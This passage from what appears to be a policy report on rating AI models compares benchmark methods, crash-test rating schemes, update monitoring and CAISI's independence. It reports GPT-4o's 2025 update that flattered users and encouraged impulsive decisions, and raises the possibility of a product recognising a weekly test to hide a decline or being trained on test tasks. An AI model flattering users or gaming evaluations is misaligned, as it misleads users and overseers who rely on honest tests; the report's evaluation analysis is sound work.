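| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking), PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 76% | 56% | 41% |
| The other six | 92% | 87% | 88% |

On the six, V4 is level with Opus 4.6, much as it was on DeepSeek's list. On the three, it is far behind.

The choice of benchmarks changed the estimate by six months, much more than the published margin of error. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above a model that performed like GPT-5, so the American frontier had risen by very roughly 55 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error equals about half a month.

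In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open-weight models, Brand and Lambert (2026) traced the large gap to the same three benchmarks and questioned each one. CAISI had run only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 and estimated the rest. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check its tasks or marking. CAISI had also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert pointed out that open models had stayed three to seven months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index since DeepSeek R1.

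They also objected to the simple scaffold, a basic loop with a fixed token budget, because developers train their models to work in richer ones, such as Claude Code. PortBench tests moving software from one programming language to another, and they cited a recent move of this kind as evidence that simple scaffolds understate what models can do. It involved a million lines of changes to Bun, a programming tool.

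CAISI's report had already addressed some of this. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science benchmark, much as it later did with GLM-5.2. It disclosed the partial run and the unusual scoring of ARC-AGI-2. It used the same scoring for every model, so the difference from the public leaderboard did not necessarily favour any model.

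The partial run may also be acceptable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which has a contributor from AISI, found that about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for the whole of several safety benchmarks. But CAISI didn't say how many hacking tasks V4 attempted or how it chose them. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave V4's estimated 32% without an error range, although every other score in the table had one.

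The complaint about scaffolds could count for either side. A richer scaffold would probably have helped V4, but it would have helped GPT-5.5 too, and nobody knows which would have gained more. Brand and Lambert themselves disagree about the true gap between open and closed models, with Brand thinking it is smaller.

Committing to benchmarks in advance stops a tester from dropping those with unwelcome results. It does not show that the benchmarks were the right ones, and CAISI's report doesn't point to a dated plan that an outsider could check. On the other hand, the six benchmarks that favour V4 are weak evidence of equality. They include SWE-bench Verified, which has many faulty tasks, and three maths tests that can't reveal a large gap because every model scored at least 90%.

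Epoch AI's index also uses item response theory, so the formula is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The groups compared differ too, since Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. "Three to eight months behind, depending on the tests" would have been a fairer headline than "eight months behind". A tester can produce such a range by recalculating the gap with each benchmark left out in turn and publishing the highest and lowest results.

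The cost comparison had even less evidence behind it, since it compared V4 with only one American model. CAISI had excluded American models that were significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The filter explains the choice, but price per token is a poor guide to total cost. A model that charges twice as much per token but needs a third as many tokens costs a third less overall, yet this filter might have excluded it. A consumer table should show the cost per completed task for every product tested.

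### Choosing what to show

The same results can look quite different depending on how the tester publishes them.

| Format | What readers would see for the four models |
| --- | --- |
| Exact ranks | GPT-5.5 first, Opus 4.6 second, V4 third, GPT-5.4 mini fourth |
| Rank ranges | GPT-5.5 first, Opus 4.6 second, V4 and GPT-5.4 mini both third or fourth |
| Bands (above 1,100, 900 to 1,100, below 900) | GPT-5.5 high, Opus 4.6 middle, the other two low |
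| Stars for maths (five stars for 90% or more) | Five stars for all four |
| A pass mark (half of PortBench) | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 pass, the other two fail |
| Separate scores | V4 at 96% to 97% on the maths tests and 44% on PortBench |
| Names withheld | The best American model is 460 points ahead of the best Chinese one |

Exact ranks are the easiest to quote but the most likely to mislead. For example, the error ranges would not support a headline saying that V4 had beaten GPT-5.4 mini. Rank ranges avoid this problem, though readers may need a moment to understand why two products are both "third or fourth".

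Bands are simpler, but a boundary can separate products that can't be told apart. If one fell at 775 points, V4 would be in a higher band than GPT-5.4 mini. It isn't always possible to avoid this by putting all such products in the same band. Suppose three products score 80%, 76% and 72%, and a gap has to exceed 5 points to count. The 76% product is tied with both of the others, but the 80% product is clearly better than the 72% one. Bands can't show all three relationships, but rank ranges can, by placing the products at one to two, one to three, and two to three.

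Pass marks suit features that should simply work. NHTSA gives stars for its crash and rollover tests but a checkmark for each driver-assistance feature that meets its requirements. The value of a checkmark depends on the test behind it. The Center for Auto Safety (2022), an American consumer group, objected to letting a car pass a pedestrian-braking test by succeeding in three of five trials. A system that works half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. Even if the rule were five out of five, a system that works 80% of the time would pass about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An AI safeguard needs many more than five trials before a checkmark means much.

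Separate scores let readers apply their own priorities. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking listed each benchmark separately, and showed Opus 4 ahead of GPT-5 on software repairs, by 66.7% to 63.0%, but well behind in maths. A programmer and a maths teacher could reasonably choose different models. But most people won't read a table of eight benchmarks for seven models, and journalists in a hurry will come up with their own average.

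American crash testers have also debated whether to combine scores into one rating. In 1996, a National Academy of Sciences study recommended that NHTSA publish an overall rating with the details underneath. GAO reported that NHTSA and IIHS both declined in 2005 to combine their crash results, partly because a good frontal score could hide a bad side score. NHTSA now combines its ratings into one, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*.

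If a scheme gives a single rating, minimum thresholds are safer than an average. Suppose one chatbot scores 95 for usefulness and 30 for safeguards, and another scores 65 and 60. Both average 62.5. If four stars require at least 50 on each, the first chatbot's usefulness can't make up for its weak safeguards. Under its 2026 rules, Euro NCAP (2025) scores each car out of 100 for safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash, and sets a minimum in all four for each star rating.

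Even "safeguards" may be too broad a category for one score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate factors explained most of the differences between them: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A model can be strict and untruthful, so a single safety score would combine faults that matter to different people.

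Withholding names makes it harder for attackers to use a ranking to choose a model, but it leaves buyers with nothing to act on. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI named some models and not others. It reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack and GLM-5.2 completed 11. It also gave an average of 28.5 steps for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it did not name. That is enough for an official who wants to know how far behind Chinese models are. But a rating scheme that names some makers and pools others will look biased, whatever the reason, and politicians can easily exploit that. The scheme should name every product in a given table or none.

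### Too many five-star products

An accurate rating can stop being useful when nearly everything scores well. GAO found in 2005 that cars had earned four or five stars in over 95% of the frontal and side crash tests NHTSA conducted the previous year. Carmakers had built safer cars, as intended, but the ratings no longer showed buyers much difference between them and gave carmakers little reason to improve further.

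Vehicles with high ratings also had weaknesses that NHTSA's stars did not cover. Of the 27 vehicles that IIHS had given its lowest rating in a side crash test, 21 had four or five stars from NHTSA for side protection. IIHS used a taller barrier, shaped like the front of an SUV, and included head injuries in its rating, while NHTSA left them out of the stars. NHTSA noted serious problems separately as "safety concerns", and GAO found 36 of these attached to vehicles with four or five stars.

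The bunching has lasted despite later changes to the tests. According to Sidley, the overwhelming majority of top-selling vehicles in the United States have four or five stars overall. In 2022 the Center for Auto Safety called this a "wall of 4 and 5 stars" and proposed grading partly on a curve. Passing every minimum standard would earn at most three stars, while four stars would require ranking in the top quarter and five in the top tenth.

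A curve keeps makers under pressure to improve but can mislead buyers. A car could lose a star because its rivals improved, even though it protects its passengers as well as before. A curve also works badly when the best products have similar scores. If 20 chatbots enter and the top eight score too closely to separate, a rule that gives five stars to the top tenth will still give them to two of the eight, largely by luck.

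NHTSA chose to add tests instead. Its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice*, from December 2024, added four driver-assistance features, including automatic braking for pedestrians, and made the tests of existing features more demanding. NHTSA planned to start with 2026 models but postponed the changes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice of postponement of the implementation of program updates*. Cars earn checkmarks for the new features, so adding them doesn't spread out the star ratings.

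Euro NCAP tightens the test itself, and now plans to update its test procedures every three years. It describes the 2026 revision as the largest since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. Because the timetable is published, carmakers know when the standard will rise and can design for it. The drawback is that five stars from one period do not mean the same as five stars from another, so such ratings need an issue date and an expiry date.

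Three years would be far too long for AI. The maths benchmarks in the V4 report, for example, had already stopped separating the models. By July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its main table and added a hacking benchmark.

Item response theory lets a tester change the tests while keeping the same scale. CAISI keeps results from older benchmarks in its calculation, so models that took both old and new tasks link the two. A scheme could use this method to keep the meaning of a score fixed while raising the score needed for five stars on announced dates. A buyer could then see that a product had lost a star because the threshold rose, not because the product got worse. The quality of the link depends on the models that took both sets of tasks, so the tester should run several old models on every new set.

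### A publication checklist

Most of these rules cost little, and CAISI's reports already follow some of them.

1. **Version.** Give the exact snapshot, where it came from, the test dates and any compression. CAISI's page says "DeepSeek V4 Pro", but the model it tested was a preview. In August DeepSeek replaced that with V4-Pro-0813, which it described as greatly improved at agent tasks, according to the model card reproduced in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. Someone who looks up the old page could easily apply its score of 800 to a model that CAISI had not tested.

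2. **Conditions.** List the scaffold, the reasoning setting, the token budget and whether filters were on. Explain any unusual units. CAISI's budget of one million "weighted" tokens counts each token a model writes in full, but counts a new token it reads at 23%, plus 2% for every token it reads, including repeats. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such choices.

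3. **Weights and task results.** Publish how much each benchmark counts, so that readers can change the weights and see whether the order holds. For secret tasks, the tester can publish which models solved "task 1", "task 2" and so on without revealing the tasks. Outsiders could then recalculate the error ranges too.

4. **Error ranges.** Say what the ± sign means, and give a range for the gap between close rivals as well as for each score. In the V4 report, the ± after each ability score is a 95% margin. In the GLM-5.2 report, the ± after each benchmark score appears to be a standard error, which is about half as wide. GLM-5.2's hacking score there is 39.3 ± 2.9, and 2.9 points is the standard error for that score on 285 tasks. A reader who took it for a 95% margin would trust the score too much.

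5. **The maker's comments.** Send each developer its own results and the test conditions before publication, with the same deadline for all, perhaps ten working days. The developer can point out factual mistakes and add a short reply, but it can't veto the result or ask for a delay because a new version is coming. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report prints Z.ai's launch claims beside its own comments. This is helpful, but it does not give Z.ai a chance to answer the findings. The deadline should be short because late ratings miss buyers. GAO noted that by the time NHTSA's brochure for 2004 cars came out, Americans had already bought over 46% of that year's new cars and trucks.

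6. **Corrections.** Keep a dated list of changes, leave the old figures visible and recalculate every product that the error affects. CAISI updated its V4 page a day after publication and its Kimi K3 page after about three weeks, and neither page says what changed. GLM-5.2's score on one hacking benchmark was 21.4% in the report dated 8 July and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, with no explanation. The 8 July report also gives a company valuation "as of July 17", so either the date is wrong or CAISI revised the report without saying so.

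7. **Details held back.** State what is missing and why, and describe it as fully as safety allows. CAISI did this reasonably well for its private test of cyber safeguards. It said that the test has 30 requests, named the kinds of attack they cover and explained how it scored the answers, but did not print the requests. Task files, working attacks and new ways round a filter can stay secret on the same terms. A product's score should not, unless the scheme said in advance that it would withhold that kind of result for everyone.

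## Keeping ratings valid when products are updated

In 2018 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests consumer products, declined to recommend the Tesla Model 3, partly because it needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, seven feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. A week after the results came out, Tesla changed the software for the anti-lock brakes and sent it to the cars remotely. Testers downloaded the update and retested the car, which stopped in 133 feet, and Consumer Reports then recommended it. Jake Fisher, who ran its car tests, had tested more than 1,000 cars in 19 years and had never seen a remote update improve one's performance on the track.

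The bad result led to a repair within about a week. But a software update can also lengthen a car's stopping distance by mistake after a tester has published a good score. That same year, some Tesla owners lost automatic emergency braking for more than a day after an update, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award*.

In 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3s and relied on cameras. Fortune (2021) reported that IIHS withdrew its top safety award from cars built without radar but kept it for those with radar. Consumer Reports removed the car from its top picks and cut its overall score from 78 to 75. When IIHS tested a camera-only Model 3, the car did as well as the radar version and regained both honours. Suspending them had been reasonable, since no independent tester had checked the new system. But in the meantime, buyers didn't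 know whether their cars had vital safety features.

### Euro NCAP's rules for updated cars

Euro NCAP's 2026 rules cover both changes that improve a car and changes that make it worse. Under the *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating lasts through the three-year period in which the car was assessed and the next two periods. A car rated in early 2026 therefore keeps its stars for almost nine years, and one rated in late 2028 keeps them for about six.

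Euro NCAP requires a carmaker to confirm every 12 months that a rated car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes keep its test scores within 10% of the original ones and don't lower its star rating. If the maker doesn't confirm this, Euro NCAP suspends the rating on its website and may end it. The comparison is always with the car that Euro NCAP tested, so small losses can't build up unnoticed. If each version were compared only with the one before it, three updates that each cut a score by 9% would all pass, even though together they would cut it by about 25%.

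When a car gets a facelift, its maker should contact Euro NCAP about four months before the new version goes on sale, list the changes and supply its own test data where needed. If the maker sends nothing, Euro NCAP may assume that the new version no longer deserves the rating.

Euro NCAP lets a maker whose car does unexpectedly badly ask for a retest, under strict conditions. The original test must have taken place within four months of the first deliveries to customers. The maker must have found the root cause, and must build the fix into new cars and update those already on the road through a recall or something equivalent. It also pays for the work. These conditions stop a maker from improving one test car and leaving its customers with the fault.

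When a car is retested, the new result replaces the original, which Euro NCAP does not publish. But if a car loses points for a badly deployed airbag and is then retested for an unrelated reason, it doesn't get those points back because the airbag works the second time. An AI tester needs the same rule, because a model that gave a dangerous answer in one run may easily give a safe one in the next.

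A maker can also improve a car that already has a published rating. Within the same three-year period, Euro NCAP will reassess it only if the maker expects a gain of at least 10% in one of the four parts of the rating. If the gain turns out smaller, Euro NCAP keeps the old scores.

NHTSA's optional tests, available since 1987, also cover models that change mid-year. According to Calspan, the maker sends evidence that the change will significantly improve the car's result and, if NHTSA agrees, the agency finds the test car itself. But no maker will volunteer for a retest after a change that made its car worse. Euro NCAP's yearly confirmation is meant to catch those changes, though it relies largely on what makers report.

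### New versions under an old name

A yearly check would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a change to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, in both ChatGPT and the developer endpoint, with no change of name. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (2026) refers to another version of GPT-5.5 Instant from June and announces the model's replacement in ChatGPT on 6 August.

One name can also cover two versions at the same time. From 6 August, ordinary ChatGPT conversations used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, still used the July version. A rating for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have needed a label giving the month and the product.

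The best-known bad update is the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing the new version on 24 April and finished the next day. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

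OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Results from its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

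To catch the fault, an outside tester would have needed to run a sycophancy test while the faulty version was in use. That version was fully deployed for only about three days, so a weekly test had less than a 50% chance of falling within that period. A ranking based on users' preferences might even have shown an improvement, since the people in OpenAI's trial had liked the faulty version.

Updates can repair faults as well. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. An outside tester with a suitable set of conversations should have noticed such a large change. A safety score from August would have underrated the October version.

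A deliberate change to ChatGPT in October 2026 had mixed results. OpenAI gave free users GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, then replaced it on 29 October with a version meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the August model. Its score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder version of the test. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, so shorter answers probably don't explain the whole fall.

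This change was easy to notice because OpenAI announced it and published the scores. It is harder to say whether the product should have lost its rating. The main HealthBench score fell by about 4%, which would be within a 10% tolerance like Euro NCAP's, but the score on the harder questions fell by about 16%, which would exceed it.

### Changes outside the model

A product can get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The developer endpoint was unaffected, so a tester using it would not have detected any of these changes.

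On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the high setting sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. It notified users of the change in the product. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but complaints continued, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. An outside tester could have noticed the new setting on the first day but might have missed its effect, which was slight in Anthropic's own tests.

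A bug introduced on 26 March was much harder to find. Claude Code was supposed to clear its old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared its reasoning at every later turn, so the agent kept losing its record of why it had done things. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. To trigger it, a tester would have had to include tasks with a break of more than an hour in the middle, as real programmers take, rather than run every task straight through.

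On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. An outside tester would almost certainly have missed such a small drop that lasted only four days.

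Faults can also occur on the servers that run a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. In one, the company sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. If the product normally solved 80% of tasks and every misdirected request had failed, its score would have dropped by only

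0.008 × 80 ≈ 0.6 points.

A routine change on 29 August made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. If misdirected requests succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, the overall success rate in that hour would still have fallen by only about 3 points. Some users fared worse than the average, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. A tester with one account might therefore have seen no fault or a severe one. The result would also have depended on where the tester bought access, since the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

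Another fault occasionally made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An outsider who collected enough answers could easily have caught this with software that looks for unexpected characters. Anthropic has since added such a check. The last fault sometimes made a model overlook the most likely next word. It depended on unrelated conditions, so the same question could work once and fail the next time. The methods for checking which model an endpoint serves might have revealed a difference, but an ordinary benchmark probably would not have.

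Anthropic's evaluations missed problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rating scheme should therefore collect complaints as well as run tests. Complaints are too noisy to justify changing a score, but a sudden rise in them is a good reason to retest early.

### Which changes should cost a product its rating

A workable rule would void a rating after some updates but not others, depending on what changed. Voiding it after every change would leave most hosted products unrated most of the time, but if ratings lasted until a product's name changed, one rating could have covered both versions of GPT-6 Luna.

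| Change | What the tester does |
| --- | --- |
| A different model behind the product | Voids the rating and runs the full test |
| A new snapshot of the same model | Runs a partial retest and carries the rating over if the scores hold |
| New instructions, tools or default effort | Runs a partial retest, as for a new snapshot |
| Weaker filters, or none | Suspends the safeguard score at once and retests it |
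| Stricter filters | Retests safeguards, and checks whether the product now refuses harmless questions |
| A serving fault | Publishes a notice with dates, and runs a partial retest if the fault lasts more than two weeks |
| A new price or screen layout | Publishes a notice and updates the cost column |
| Retirement | Marks the product as withdrawn and keeps the result in an archive |

A partial retest should sample every part of the full test, not only the part the developer meant to change. For example, a change Anthropic made to shorten replies also led to worse code. The two-week limit for serving faults is arbitrary, but without some limit a developer could describe any lasting decline as a temporary fault.

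"The scores hold" needs a definition too, and Euro NCAP's 10% tolerance works badly for safety scores near the top of the scale. If a chatbot's rate of safe answers falls from 98% to 90%, its score drops by only about 8%, but it gives five times as many harmful answers. A 10% rule would also miss real improvements. Suppose a chatbot responded badly to 10% of people in distress, and an update as effective as OpenAI's in October 2025 cut that to between 2% and 3.5%. Its score would rise by 7% to 9%, too little for a reassessment. For safety, the tester should set the tolerance on the failure rate, for example by requiring a retest if failures rise by more than a quarter and chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

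The rule works only if the tester knows about changes. The tester can ask each developer to report changes when they happen and to confirm every month that there have been no others. A scheme without legal powers can't force a developer to answer, but it can print "not confirmed since 3 March" next to the score.

A developer with a one-star rating could refuse to confirm anything, or release a trivial update, to get the rating suspended and make the bad result disappear. The old score should stay on the page, with its date and version, until a new one replaces it. The tester should also bar companies from advertising a suspended score, because a company with a good rating would want to keep using it. Euro NCAP already bars such advertising when it suspends the rating of a car that nobody has registered.

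A tester can use a developer's own data to support a confirmation but shouldn't rely on it alone. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate (how often the model states false things) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found that the figure changed to 2% within hours and later went back to 4.2%. On 22 September, OpenAI also revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had set up the earlier evaluations incorrectly. Neither case shows dishonesty, and OpenAI recorded the second correction in a dated list of changes, which is good practice. But a tester that had relied on these numbers would have had to correct its own confirmation, so testers should repeat a random sample of the developer's results.

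Developers also need a way to request a retest after a fix. Euro NCAP's condition that customers must get the fix is easy to meet for a hosted chatbot but much harder for an open-weight model, because old copies stay in use. Its root-cause condition may be too strict for AI. OpenAI's early view was that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had combined to cause the GPT-4o failure. A developer can fix such a problem without fully understanding it. The tester could instead ask for evidence that the fix works on cases the developer did not use to design it.

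The developer should pay for the retest, the tester should use new tasks, and both results should stay public. Retest requests should also be limited, perhaps to one per product every three months, because a developer could otherwise keep asking until it got a lucky score.

### Watching for changes nobody announces

To catch changes that developers don't report, or don't know about, a tester can repeat a fixed set of tasks every week. Suppose it has 200 tasks and has run them often enough to know that a product normally solves 80%. Even if nothing has changed, the weekly score will vary by chance, with a standard error of at most

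√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The true figure is probably lower, because the tasks are the same every week.

Suppose the tester raises an alarm when the score is more than 1.64 standard errors below normal, or below about 75.3%. An unchanged product will fall that low in 5% of weeks, which means

52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year.

For an 80% chance of an alarm at the first test after a real decline, the product's true success rate has to drop by about

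(1.64 + 0.84) × 2.8 ≈ 7 points.

The tester can reduce false alarms by setting a lower threshold, but it will then miss larger declines. The table shows this tradeoff, including for a scheme that monitors 40 products.

| Alarm if the score is below | False alarms a year, one product | False alarms a year, 40 products | Drop with an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75.3% | 2.6 | 104 | 7 points |
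| 73.4% | 0.5 | 21 | 9 points |
| 71.3% | 0.05 | 2 | 11 points |

Two false alarms a week would exhaust a small team and annoy developers. But with the strictest threshold, a product could drop from solving 80% of tasks to 70% and still have a good chance of passing that week.

Running the tasks again straight after an alarm works better. If the tester acts only when both runs fall below 75.3%, chance will produce a false alarm in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of weeks. That is about one every eight years for each product, or five a year for 40 products. The tester has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 8 points, so this method beats the middle row of the table on both false alarms and detection. The extra runs add only about 5% to the year's work.

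Smaller declines take more attempts to detect. If the 3% drop that Anthropic found in Claude Code was a drop of 3 points, a single weekly run with the first threshold would raise an alarm less than 30% of the time. The tester would need about 1,100 attempts a week, or five to six runs of each task, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging four weekly scores takes fewer attempts and can detect a drop of about 3.5 points, but only after the decline has lasted a month, and Anthropic removed the instruction well before then.

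An alarm shows only that performance on these tasks has fallen. The tester should ask the developer what changed, then run the partial retest before altering the rating. It should also investigate a sudden rise, since the developer may have improved the product or trained it on the test tasks, which pass through the developer's servers 52 times a year. A product that recognises the weekly test could hide a decline, so some of the tasks should look like ordinary requests. The test will also miss changes that its tasks don't measure, as 200 programming tasks would have missed GPT-4o's flattery however often the tester ran them.

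### Testing takes longer than some versions last

Even with perfect monitoring, a full test may take so long that its results arrive too late. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. But the published version includes a valuation dated 17 July, which suggests that it came out at least 31 days after the release.

The first version of GPT-6 Luna lasted 22 days in ChatGPT. If testing took 22 days, as the earlier of CAISI's dates implies, a tester that started on launch day would have published on the day OpenAI replaced the model. Giving the developer ten working days to comment would have added two weeks, for a total of 36 days. The previous model for free users, GPT-5.6 Luna, lasted about two months, from 6 August to 7 October, so a rating that took 36 days would have been current for 26 days.

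CAISI's report stayed valid longer because GLM-5.2 is open-weight. Even if Z.ai releases a successor, anyone who keeps the June files still has the model CAISI tested. The developer of a hosted product can help by keeping the tested snapshot available through its endpoint until the tester finishes, but the result may then describe a version that app users no longer get.

Testing in stages is more useful. The tester can use automated tasks to give a provisional score within a few days of a release, then add slower work, such as expert marking and attacks on safeguards, if the version stays in use long enough. The developer could also supply an update early, as carmakers do before a facelift. Four months' notice is unrealistic for companies that release new versions every few weeks, but two weeks might be enough for a partial retest. The tester would still have to repeat some of the work on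 an ordinary account after release, as with any sample a developer submits.

When a product has several versions a year, the tester can also publish how much its score changes from version to version. Suppose one chatbot's last four versions scored 81, 80, 82 and 81, and another's scored 90, 70, 88 and 76. Both average 81. An office that uses a chatbot every day and can't choose the version would probably be better off with the first.

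## Keeping the tester independent

The people running a rating scheme may not be free to follow its rules, though this report has so far assumed that they are. A minister can stop a report, and a department may want its own country's products to win. A company that pays for a test may expect a good result, and a tester that needs a developer's help may go easy on it. Some protections, such as choosing laboratories at random, are easy to introduce, but others probably need a law.

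### The battery additive that cost a director his job

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, went through a fight of this kind in 1953, when it was still called the National Bureau of Standards. Since the 1920s the bureau had tested additives that supposedly revived car batteries. It found them useless and sent a notice saying so to anyone who asked. In the late 1940s a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling a powdered additive called AD-X2, which he said could double or triple a battery's life. The bureau refused his request to exempt AD-X2 from its notice, and its own tests found no effect. According to the American Physical Society (APS, 2024), the bureau's head, Allen Astin, personally supervised another test in May 1952, using a procedure that Ritchie had said would prove the powder worked. Astin later testified that even Ritchie couldn't tell the treated batteries from the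 untreated ones.

In February 1953 the Post Office relied on these tests when it barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. But the new Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, sided with Ritchie. *Political currents* (Martin, 2025) notes that Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Weeks persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the ban and, on 24 March, asked for Astin's resignation. He complained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place".

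Nearly 400 of the bureau's staff said they would leave with Astin, and scientific societies protested. On 17 April Weeks agreed to keep him while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. The Academy upheld the bureau's work that autumn, and Astin stayed until 1969.

Although Astin kept his job, Ritchie stayed in business. At about the time of the Academy's report, the Post Office dropped its fraud order, citing a Senate committee's view that it was still unsettled whether AD-X2 worked. Some senators could not believe that so many experienced people would keep buying a useless powder. The bureau's scientists had a plausible explanation. Ritchie's instructions also told users to clean the battery's posts, top up the fluid and charge it slowly, and those steps alone could revive a weak battery. But Astin told the senators only what he knew for certain. A chatbot company could likewise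 point to its millions of happy users after a bad score, so a tester should be ready to explain why users might not notice a fault.

Written rules did little to protect Astin. Weeks had the power to remove him, but backed down under public pressure and the threat of losing hundreds of staff. Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, did not have that kind of support. Martin writes that opponents of Condon's outspoken liberalism hounded him out of the post in 1951.

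### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. Within days the White House asked him to resign, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Chris Fall took over. In May, on White House instructions, CAISI took down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

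On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies a larger part in testing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form. The order sets up a government review period before a model's release, and classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency (NSA) administers. About a week later, Hindustan Times reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally.

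Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a 26 June letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 nevertheless appeared in July. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting director. Three days later, CAISI and Britain's AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

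In August, five Democratic senators sent a letter asking which officials evaluated frontier models and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking (U.S. Senate, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary that month to justify the directors' departures and the block on publishing. He wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both men, which conflicts with the department's account of Fall's exit.

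In late September a further executive order required departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI then became CAISSI. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. By then Cairncross was also leaving, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*.

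The halt covered assessments of particular models, and the centre has continued to publish advice on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide from the centre, came out on 24 November for public comment. Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. The two July assessments are harder to explain. Both were about new Chinese models, so the White House may have made an exception for those or approved each report separately. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is consistent with a halt on assessments if that is what "research" means here.

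The reports that did appear had also become narrower. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to research the subject and publish "as appropriate". This change probably predates the June halt, because the V4 report in May covered only capability and cost.

### The case for secrecy

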